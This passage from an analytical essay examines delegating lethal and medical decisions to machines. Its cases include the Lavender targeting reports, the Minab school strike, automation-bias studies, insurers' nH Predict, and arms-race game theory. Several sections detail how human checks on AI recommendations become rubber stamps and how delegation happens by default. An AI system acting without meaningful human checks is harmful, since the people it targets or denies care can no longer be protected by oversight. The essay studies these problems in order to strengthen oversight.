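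A more serious problem is that people who can make exceptions do not make them evenly. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's mandatory death sentence for first-degree murder, partly because it left no room to consider the individual defendant. Georgia let juries consider the defendant, but when David Baldus and colleagues studied the state's murder cases from the 1970s, they estimated that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high if the victim was white as if the victim was black, after accounting for many other factors.

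A formula ranks most American patients waiting for a liver transplant, and people decide the cases that it fits badly. Doctors who believe that the score understates a patient's danger can ask a review board to give the patient higher priority. Until 2019, eleven regional boards handled these requests, and they differed in what they approved, so a patient's chances depended partly on where she was listed. A national board then replaced them to make decisions more consistent.

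In a crash, nobody has time to make an exception. There are too few livers, so making an exception for one patient always means that another goes without. Likewise, a doctor who gives the bed to the woman of 34 out of pity takes it from the woman of 71. In war, an army could let its soldiers cancel a machine's attacks but not add targets. Prejudice might still affect whom they spared, but their discretion would not expose anyone to an attack that the machine would not have made.

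Mercy has value partly because it saves lives, and those lives can be compared with the lives that accuracy saves. If soldiers spare 3 lawful targets in every 100 but also kill 10 civilians by mistake, their mercy does not make up for their errors. Mercy is therefore another reason to demand greater accuracy from a machine. It would be a reason that no gain in accuracy could outweigh only if the chance of mercy mattered more than the number of people who survive.

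### Being heard

Even if the decision is correct, a patient denied a hospital bed may want to mention something her records leave out, hear why she was denied it, or argue that the hospital's rule is unfair. One argument for keeping the decision human is that anyone with power over her life owes her a chance to do these things, and only someone who can listen and be persuaded can give her that chance. Heyns sees a similar idea in legal systems' reluctance to try people in their absence.

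The legal scholar Aziz Huq examines government decisions on matters such as bail and welfare in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), and concludes that a general right to a human decision is not justified. He considers four possible grounds for such a right and finds none sufficient: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machines do not reason enough or treat people as individuals, and that machine decisions harm third parties. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with built-in protection for due process, privacy and equality.

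Most of what the patient wants does not require a human to decide. A perfectly accurate program would already have used any relevant fact she could add, and a hospital using a less accurate one could let her enter the fact herself. The program could explain its choice more exactly than many doctors could, by showing how much the bed would raise each patient's chance of survival. Chatbots can also respond to her objections, although it is debatable whether they listen in the sense that matters here.

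Her objection to the rule is different, because accuracy cannot settle it. She needs to reach someone with the authority to change the rule. That person doesn't have to allocate every bed, and an ethics committee could hear objections before the next shortage. But a committee that meets next month cannot help a patient who may die tonight. A hospital that uses such a program therefore has good reason to offer an urgent appeal, if it can hear one without leaving the bed empty for long.

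On the battlefield, soldiers seldom give their targets a chance to plead for their lives. A soldier cannot plead with the crew of a distant gun. He can surrender, and the law then forbids attacking him, but a weapon that never made mistakes would also recognise his surrender. Similarly, a pedestrian about to be hit cannot plead with a human driver any more than with a self-driving car. Policing is different, because an officer can often talk to an armed suspect before using force. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns calling the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

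### Soldiers who refuse to fire

Rulers who want to kill many people have usually needed many others to do it, some of whom may refuse. Machines would obey, so a ruler with enough of them would not need to worry about refusal. The human-rights lawyer Kenneth Roth gives the example of Egypt's 2011 uprising in a Guardian column (2026). The army made clear it would not fire on the protesters, which Roth says ensured President Hosni Mubarak's fall. With autonomous weapons, he argues, Mubarak might have stayed in power.

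Several facts complicate the Egyptian example. The defence minister of the time later said that nobody had asked the army to fire, and an official inquiry counted at least 846 deaths in the uprising, many of them caused by police. In August 2013, Egyptian security forces killed more than 800 people while clearing a protest camp in Cairo. Roth's column also describes Israeli intelligence officers who routinely passed along targets chosen by software without questioning them. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, acknowledges that soldiers and police officers violate people's rights too.

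The possibility of refusal can restrain a ruler even if most soldiers would obey. Suppose he needs ten units to crush a protest, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If a single refusal could bring him down, giving the order would be a large risk. Real units influence each other, so the true figure might be much higher or lower. Machines that always obeyed would remove the risk of refusal.

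The same independence allows soldiers to overthrow an elected government. In July 2013, Egypt's army removed Mohamed Morsi, elected president the year before. Heyns repeats the remark that robots neither question their commanders nor stage coups. Whether that makes them dangerous depends on who commands them and whether courts and voters can restrain that person. Engineers might program weapons not to fire on crowds, but a ruler who controlled the software could remove the restriction.

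Greater accuracy doesn't answer the argument for keeping soldiers who can refuse orders, because more accurate weapons make a force that always obeys more dangerous to protesters. But the argument doesn't require a person to approve every attack. An army could keep enough soldiers for their refusal to matter, or a state could ban autonomous weapons from policing while allowing them against enemy ships.

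The argument that people can refuse orders matters little to the choice of who gets a hospital bed, unless someone uses the program to persecute people. If a regime ordered that its opponents be put last, doctors might refuse, but a program would apply the order. The argument matters even less to car crashes, because nobody relies on drivers to refuse political orders just before a collision.

### The price of a human choice

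The table shows how strong each argument is in the three cases, and whether saving enough lives with a machine could outweigh it.

| Argument | Strike on a person | Last intensive-care bed | Unavoidable crash | Could lives saved outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Most plausible here | Weak | Weak | Not according to Heyns and Asaro, but their critics have good replies |
| Right reasons | Some force | Little force; may favour the machine | May favour the machine | Yes |
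| Mercy | Some force | Some force, at another patient's expense | None | Yes |
| Being heard | Weak in battle, stronger in policing | Strong, though an appeal may be enough | None | Yes |
| Refusal | Strong when a state targets its own people | Weak, except against persecution | Almost none | Better aim does not help; other checks on power might |

In the previous section's invented example, keeping the decisions human would lead to one extra death for every 100 decisions. Someone who values mercy or a hearing might find that too many, but accept one extra death per million. Someone who objects absolutely to AI making these decisions has to accept any number of extra deaths.

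In war, if human soldiers make more mistakes than machines would, more civilians die, though the dignity at stake is mostly that of enemy fighters. Those fighters may gain the assurance that a person chose to kill them, but they still die. Heyns could answer that it is wrong to violate one person's rights to save others, just as it would be wrong to torture a prisoner to save a village. That would be a good answer if killing a soldier by machine wronged him as seriously as torture does, but the comparisons with artillery and landmines make this hard to believe.

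An army may be able to keep a person in the decision without giving up the machine's accuracy. Suppose soldiers wrongly decide to attack 2 in every 100 civilians they assess, and a machine wrongly selects 1 in 100. If the weapon fires only when both choose to attack, and their errors are independent, it attacks 2 civilians in every 10,000. More enemy fighters would escape, but civilians would be safer than if either decided alone.

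This works because an army can usually hold fire when the soldier and the machine disagree. A hospital cannot settle a disagreement by leaving the bed empty, and there is no time to consult anyone when a car is about to crash. The case for human-only decisions is therefore stronger for strikes than for hospital beds or car crashes, even for people who reject absolute principles. The case is weaker when a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile, or when jamming prevents a person from answering. It also depends on soldiers making their own judgement. If they simply approve whatever the machine selects, the weapon will attack 1 civilian in 100, as it would without them.

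## Does a person who signs off on the machine's choice keep the decision human?

A soldier who approves whatever a machine selects does not make it more accurate, but he may still be useful because there is somebody to question, discipline or put on trial if the weapon kills a family. Many people want a person involved in the decision partly because they fear that otherwise nobody would answer for the deaths.

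### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We usually blame a person for what a machine does only if she could have known what it would do and could have prevented it. An engineer who fits a lift with a weak cable meets both conditions. Matthias argued that the maker of a machine that keeps learning after its sale may meet neither, because its behaviour comes to depend on what it has encountered since. The operator may be no better able to predict it. Society then has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

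Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does not malfunction. Perhaps it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers could not foresee this choice, and may even have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes act unpredictably. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for each death, so he concludes that it is wrong for armies to use such weapons.

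Johannes Himmelreich replies in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander can control an outcome that another agent brings about. She has this control if, across a range of similar situations, the people would die if she gave the order and live if she did not. Simpson and Müller focus on institutions instead. If a weapon kills more civilians than its tolerance level allows, they would blame whoever set the level wrongly, built the weapon badly or used it in conditions it was not meant for.

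These replies close most of the gap. Testing can show a commander how often a weapon goes wrong, though not when. If a weapon mistakes 1 civilian in 100 for a fighter, and she sends it into a village where it will meet 300 civilians, she should expect about three wrongful deaths. Not knowing which people would die does not excuse her. The gap remains for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed. In those cases, a state can compensate the families without proving anyone's fault, though some families will want more than money.

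Armies and hospitals usually try to avoid the problem by keeping a human in the loop. But it is fair to blame this person for the machine's mistakes only if she had a real chance of catching them.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after getting advice from a supposed human analyst or AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly biased against its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make someone a worse reviewer. However, the participants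 were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

In early 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school described a more complete form of deference, which they called "cognitive surrender". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains that a person in this state stops thinking the problem through and adopts the AI's judgement as their own. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and let some of them consult a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working alone, and when it was wrong, they scored about 15 points lower.

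Doctors also tend to follow a machine's wrong suggestions when they read medical images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

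Explaining the machine's advice may not help much either. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without help. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by about 11 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on made no significant difference. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave chatbot advice to 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received only sound advice scored about 85 per cent, and those whose advice included some planted errors scored about 73 per cent.

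These were all tests with invented or old cases, and doctors may take more care when a patient is waiting. But soldiers have made similar mistakes in combat. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the Patriot system classified the jet as an incoming missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, and a British inquiry noted that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

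A person can see a danger and still fail to step in. The Straits Times column also mentions an experiment at Volvo in which 21 of 76 drivers let a semi-autonomous car hit an object in the road. The 21 had their eyes on the object but expected the car to deal with it. Instructions about the car's limits did not prevent this.

Deference greatly reduces the benefit of a second opinion. In the earlier example, the weapon alone would attack 100 in every 10,000 civilians. Requiring a soldier to agree reduced that to 2, because their errors were independent. If the soldier instead approves four of every five of the weapon's wrong selections, they attack 80, so he prevents a fifth of the wrongful attacks instead of 98 per cent.

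An army could restore some of the independence of the person who signs off by making them record their own judgement before they see the machine's choice. But then they have to do all the work the machine was meant to save.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, concludes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that most research shows people cannot provide the protection such policies promise. He argues that requiring human oversight can also do harm, because it makes officials feel safe adopting a flawed algorithm and helps them and the vendor escape blame. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, he would require it to produce evidence that its reviewers can do the job.

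People can also reject good advice. Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. So a reviewer who often overrides the machine isn't necessarily a good one. People and machines can still work well together in some cases, which is consistent with Green's conclusion. The radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial found more cancers with a program than without one. They had the image in front of them and time to study it.

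### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of a reviewer without that time comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli military allegedly used to mark men as suspected militants. His sources were six intelligence officers who had all used AI to identify targets during the war. According to the Guardian's report, reposted by Ednews, four of them said Lavender had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 men.

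According to an excerpt from Abraham's article in Longreads (2024), the army allowed officers early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. He did dozens a day and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources quoted by Ynetnews said the army had approved Lavender's wide use after a random sample suggested it was right about 90 per cent of the time.

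The Israeli military denies much of this. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the Lavender database is not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. The officers' account differs on civilian harm too. According to a column reposted by Formosa Deportiva, the army accepted in advance up to 20 civilian deaths for killing a single suspected low-level fighter.

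Both accounts of the review can be partly true, since the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the officers are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how many names they rejected. In September 2026, more officers gave testimony in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor. Reason reports that the military denies the film's allegations and has begun investigating the leaking of classified material.

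The table estimates how much review was possible if the officers' numbers are right. It assumes that officers review all 37,000 names once, working eight hours a day for 30 days.

| Time per name | Total working time | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 26 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 155 |

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have signed off the entire list in a month. Studying each name for an hour would have taken 155 officers. That is a lot of trained analysts, but not an impossible number for an army that had called up some 300,000 reservists. A single officer's workload doesn't explain the haste either. If he approved 50 targets a day at 20 seconds each, he spent about 17 minutes a day on it. He may have had other duties, but commanders also wanted targets quickly, and he may not have believed that checking would improve them.

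Some officers had a reason to believe that. One, quoted in the reposted column, trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Supporters of delegation make the same argument from bias, and he may have been right about the soldier. But if 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 men, women or boys who were not militants. Checking for women would catch only a few of them. If 5 of every 100 wrong names belonged to women, for example, the check would leave the other 95 and raise the list's accuracy from 90 per cent to about 90.5.

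### Many reviewers and one old record

A strike with many more people in the loop went wrong in Iran. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

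The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old record therefore went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps officers plan attacks. The site became a recommended target for the first day of the war, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets.

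Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all take part in approving a target. According to the officials, some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies.

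It is unclear how much AI contributed to the strike on the Minab school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. An officer working entirely on paper could have made the same mistake. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that planners may not have used the part of Maven that runs on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes a CNN source who blamed "obviously old info".

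The speed matters whatever the role of AI. The officials said that Maven had condensed into minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school. If a proper comparison of satellite images takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is a little over six working days for a team of ten and about three months for one person. The law did not require the team's review, and nobody knows whether it would have caught the error, but a small part of the time that the software saved could have been spent on the check.

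Minab also shows that a responsibility gap can be political as well as philosophical. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". There are therefore people to hold responsible, at least in principle, but the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials plan to withhold the inquiry's findings until after the elections.

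### The moral crumple zone

When an institution looks for someone to blame, it may choose the person who was nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, Elish wrote in 2019, the human operator may, by accident or by design, bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

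A fatal crash in Arizona fits her description in part. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber, they found, had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut its crews from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

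Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had given one person the dull task of watching a car that usually drove well, and people lose focus on tasks like that. Punishing her alone gave the company little reason to change the task.

The officers who processed the Minab target could end up in a similar position. The Asser Institute argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians. That may be right about some of them. But other people cut the civilian-harm team, demanded 1,000 strikes in a day and left the 2019 warning in a separate system, and they can do so again if only the staff face trial.

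People can also misuse the idea of a crumple zone to excuse a careless reviewer. How much blame a reviewer deserves depends on how much control she had, so an officer who had ten minutes to review a decision and spent 20 seconds should not get to blame the software.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, as a demand for something more than a person with a button. The Pentagon prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves open what level is appropriate. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give the most developed philosophical account of the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

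- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour has to change with the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and with the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's actions back to at least one person, among those who designed or operate it, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

Sparrow's imaginary aircraft fails the tracking condition because the soldiers' surrender gave its commander a decisive reason not to attack them but made no difference to what the aircraft did. A weapon that works as intended can meet the tracking condition and still fail the tracing condition, if the officer in charge has no idea what might cause it to make errors.

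Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. A driverless car that slows when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow it, responds to a reason its engineers care about. If those engineers also understand the car's limits and answer for them, people can have meaningful control with nobody behind the wheel. A bombing may fail both conditions even if an officer approves it after a 20-second check. Someone who thinks dignity requires a person to consider every killing would reject this account as too permissive, but she should object at least as much to the 20-second check.

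The conditions are also hard to measure. Almost any officer can claim to understand a system, and engineers and commanders may disagree about which reasons are relevant. An institution that relies on a person's approval to meet the conditions can test that approval with four checks that are more practical.

A reviewer needs enough time to judge the case without the machine, or at least to examine its weakest points. An institution can measure how long that takes, multiply that time by the number of cases and see whether it has enough staff. If it doesn't, it must hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

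The reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the machine. A doctor choosing which of three patients gets the last intensive-care bed can examine them herself. If she sees only the program's ranked list, she can check the arithmetic but not whether the program has confused two patients' records. At Minab the useful evidence existed, but it was not where the reviewers would see it.

A reviewer may have the authority to refuse a program's recommendation but still face pressure to accept it. For example, a doctor may have to write a justification when she departs from the program's ranking, but not when she follows it. If she overrules the program and her patient dies, a lawyer can ask why. She is much less likely to have to explain why she followed a bad recommendation. A hospital could require a short reason in both cases, or protect doctors who refuse in good faith. An intelligence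 officer faces similar pressure when a commander keeps asking for more targets.

A low number of refusals can show that reviewers are approving recommendations without properly checking them. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and its reviewers refuse only 10, at least 90 wrong recommendations go ahead. But a higher number does not prove that the reviewers are good, because a reviewer who refuses 100 recommendations at random has the same total as one who refuses 100 after examining the evidence.

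| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations refused | Right recommendations refused | Wrong recommendations that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at random | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Examines the evidence | 60 | 40 | 40 |

To test whether reviewers catch the machine's errors, an institution needs to know which recommendations were wrong, and in war it may never find out. It can instead plant errors of its own. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. An army could add known civilians to the list of proposed targets, provided that it blocked any attack on them, and a hospital could plant wrong recommendations for invented patients. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published such a test of the people who review its targets.

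Some uses leave a person too little time to review the machine's choice. A ship's crew with ten seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot study the evidence, and asking a sailor to confirm each shot would mostly provide someone to blame. The captain can decide earlier when and where to switch the system on, and against what kinds of object. She may have hours to decide, charts of nearby shipping and air traffic, and the authority to leave the system off. It would be more accurate to say that the weapon acts alone within limits she set, and that she is responsible for those limits.

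## How does delegation come about without anyone deciding on it?

The ship's captain decides to switch her system on, and an inquiry could later ask her why. Many organisations never make such a decision. They buy a program that only gives advice, adjust their work to it over several years, and end up with a machine that acts on its own. In this kind of delegation, called delegation by default, many small purchases and adjustments add up to a change that nobody decided on.

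### From advice to autonomy

Imagine a military headquarters with ten analysts, each working eight hours a day. An analyst needs four hours to find a target and one hour to check it, so together they get through 16 targets a day. The army then buys software that finds the targets. The analysts can now spend all their time checking, so they get through 80 targets a day while still spending an hour on each.

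The workload then grows to match the software. Commanders who used to plan for 16 targets a day find uses for 480. Checking each one for an hour would take 60 analysts, but the headquarters still has ten, so each check lasts ten minutes. When a war starts and commanders want 2,400 targets a day, each check lasts two minutes.

By now the check is the only slow part of the process, and some targets move away before analysts approve them. A manager sees that analysts reject only 1 proposal in 100 and concludes that checking achieves little. She may be right about a two-minute check, but she can't tell from that figure what an hour-long check would have caught. She lets the software go ahead unless an analyst objects, at first only for kinds of target that analysts have never rejected.

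| Stage | Targets a day | Time for each check | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 16 | 1 hour | None |
| The software finds targets | 80 | 1 hour | Recommends |
| Commanders ask for more | 480 | 10 minutes | Recommends |
| War begins | 2,400 | 2 minutes | Recommends, with routine approval |
| The manager drops approval | More than 2,400 | Whatever time an analyst can spare | Acts unless a person stops it |

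Nobody in this example decided that a machine should choose whom to kill. The purchasing office bought an aid for analysts, commanders asked for more targets, and a manager removed a delay. Going back would be much harder, because returning to hour-long checks would cut the number of targets from 2,400 a day to 80, and the analysts who knew how to find targets without the software may have left.

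Parts of this sequence appeared in the American campaign in Iran. Maven sped up work on target lists and the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm team, though nobody has shown that the speedup caused the cut.

Gradual delegation can also be a sensible way to learn what a machine does well. Lifts once had human operators, and few passengers want them back. But while a passenger notices at once if a lift stops at the wrong floor, an army may never investigate most of its strikes, so it can shorten its checks for years without learning what harm this does.

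### Health insurers and nH Predict

American health insurers provide a civilian example. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought, built nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with about six million others. Officially, the program only informs decisions about care. But naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the program's prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The medical news outlet STAT reported that the previous target had been 3 per cent.

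A target like this can turn a prediction into a decision without any change to the software. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients and the program predicts 20 days for each, or 400 days in total. Even if the target applies to the average stay rather than to each patient, a 3 per cent margin gives her 12 extra days and a 1 per cent margin gives her four. With the 1 per cent margin, if one patient needs an extra week, she has to send others home early or miss her target.

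The best-known lawsuit concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The complaint, filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleges that about 90 per cent of such refusals were reversed when appealed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

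The first figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed, though many people have repeated it as the program's error rate. If 10,000 patients lose cover and 0.2 per cent appeal, 20 cases get a second look and 18 of those patients win, but nobody examines the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent. The low number of appeals is also worrying because, even if most refusals were wrong, the company would hear about very few of them.

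UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed: breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan's documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the court can examine who made them without judging how well the software performed. The case has not yet reached a verdict.

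Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a class action on nearly the same facts. Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx, which its doctors allegedly used to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the patients asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people.

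### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. At the invented headquarters, anyone could have attached conditions to the software on the day the army bought it, but nobody knew how short the checks would become. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, so that mistakes do less harm. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem.

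His dilemma is less of an excuse for buyers today than it might seem. Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, so a hospital or army that buys a program to make recommendations can expect its staff to defer to them. The buyer may not know how much they will defer, but it could measure that before it came to depend on the program.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner thinks people seldom ask how a technology will change who holds authority or what people expect of one another. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he calls this "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking through changes that remake the conditions of our lives. He argues that we think of technologies as tools that we pick up, use and put down again, so we ask whether they work and leave the rest to engineers. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he describes a related habit, "reverse adaptation", in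 which people adjust their goals to fit the means they have. For example, the commanders had no use for 480 targets a day until they had software that could find them.

If Collingridge is right, organisations need ways to undo their choices. Winner's argument, if right, means they also need someone responsible for asking whether to undo them. But sleepwalking is a poor description of the people who plan autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has had a written policy on these weapons since 2012, and campaigners and diplomats have argued over them for more than a decade. Officials who know exactly what they are giving up may still go ahead because they expect a rival to.

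### When a rival might delegate first

Suppose two hostile states each choose whether to let weapons fire without a person's approval, and each scores the results for itself. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both delegate, because then neither gains an advantage and both risk accidents. A state that holds back while the other delegates gets 1. The outcome depends on what a state gets if it delegates while the other holds back.

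| One state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Delegate | 4 in the first version, 2.5 in the second | 2 |

Suppose a state gets 4 if it alone delegates, 3 if neither state does, 2 if both do, and 1 if only its rival does. Whatever its rival does, each state does better by delegating, so both delegate and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises not to delegate don't help unless somebody can enforce them, because each state gains by breaking its own.

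If delegating alone pays only 2.5, a state does best by doing what its rival does. Call the chance that the rival holds back *p*. On average, the state gets:

- 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* if it holds back
- 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* if it delegates

Holding back is at least as good as delegating when 1 + 2*p* ≥ 2 + 0.5*p*. That means 1.5*p* ≥ 1, so *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, must be at least two thirds. This version is called a stag hunt, or assurance game. Both states can be content to hold back, but only if they trust each other enough. A state that thinks its rival has a 60 per cent chance of holding back will delegate, even though it would rather neither did.

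The more a state gains by delegating alone, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back makes sense. If the payoff from delegating alone is *x*, where *x* is between 2 and 3, the state should hold back only when *p*, the probability that its rival will hold back, is at least 1/(4 − *x*). When *x* is 2.8, the state has to be about 83 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. At 3 it has to be certain, and above 3 it does better by delegating even if it is certain.

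Which game two real states are playing depends on how much better a weapon performs without an operator and how long that advantage lasts. The gain may be small where the radio link works and there are seconds to spare. Suppose a state gets 4 in a year when it alone delegates, but its rival copies the weapon after the first year. The state then gets 4 once and 2 every year after that, instead of the 3 a year it would get if both held back. Its total is the same either way after two years, and lower after three. It might still delegate if it expected to win the war in the first year.

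Trust is hard to build because a drone that needs human approval to strike can look the same as one that doesn't. An army can also remove the approval step with a software update, which makes limits on delegation harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. This is one of the difficulties in treaty talks. A state can also wrongly believe that it would gain most by delegating while its rival does not. It then delegates, its rival follows, and the rival's response seems to confirm that the race was unavoidable.

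These scores include only what the two states care about. Civilians in a third country might be worse off when both states delegate, but their losses affect a state's choice only if its leaders care about them.

### Jamming and money

In Ukraine, a jammer near the target can cut a drone's link to its operator during the final approach, so both armies turned to last-mile guidance, in which software steers the drone over that stretch. At the hit rates reported earlier, an army would need about seven drones per hit with an operator steering to the end (15 per cent), but only about 1.3 with last-mile guidance (75 per cent).

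The pilot still chooses the target, but only if the link lasts long enough for her to see it. If jamming covers the whole area, the army has to let software choose or give up the attack. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no link to jam. An engineer can describe each of these changes as a solution to a radio problem, although the last one also removes the person from the choice of target.

Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to remove the operator from long-range attacks, and a weaker one near the front line.

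The United States is preparing to buy many more drones. In its 2027 budget proposal, the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before (Task & Purpose, *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*). That is more than the $52.8 billion requested for the whole Marine Corps (The Cipher Brief, *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*).

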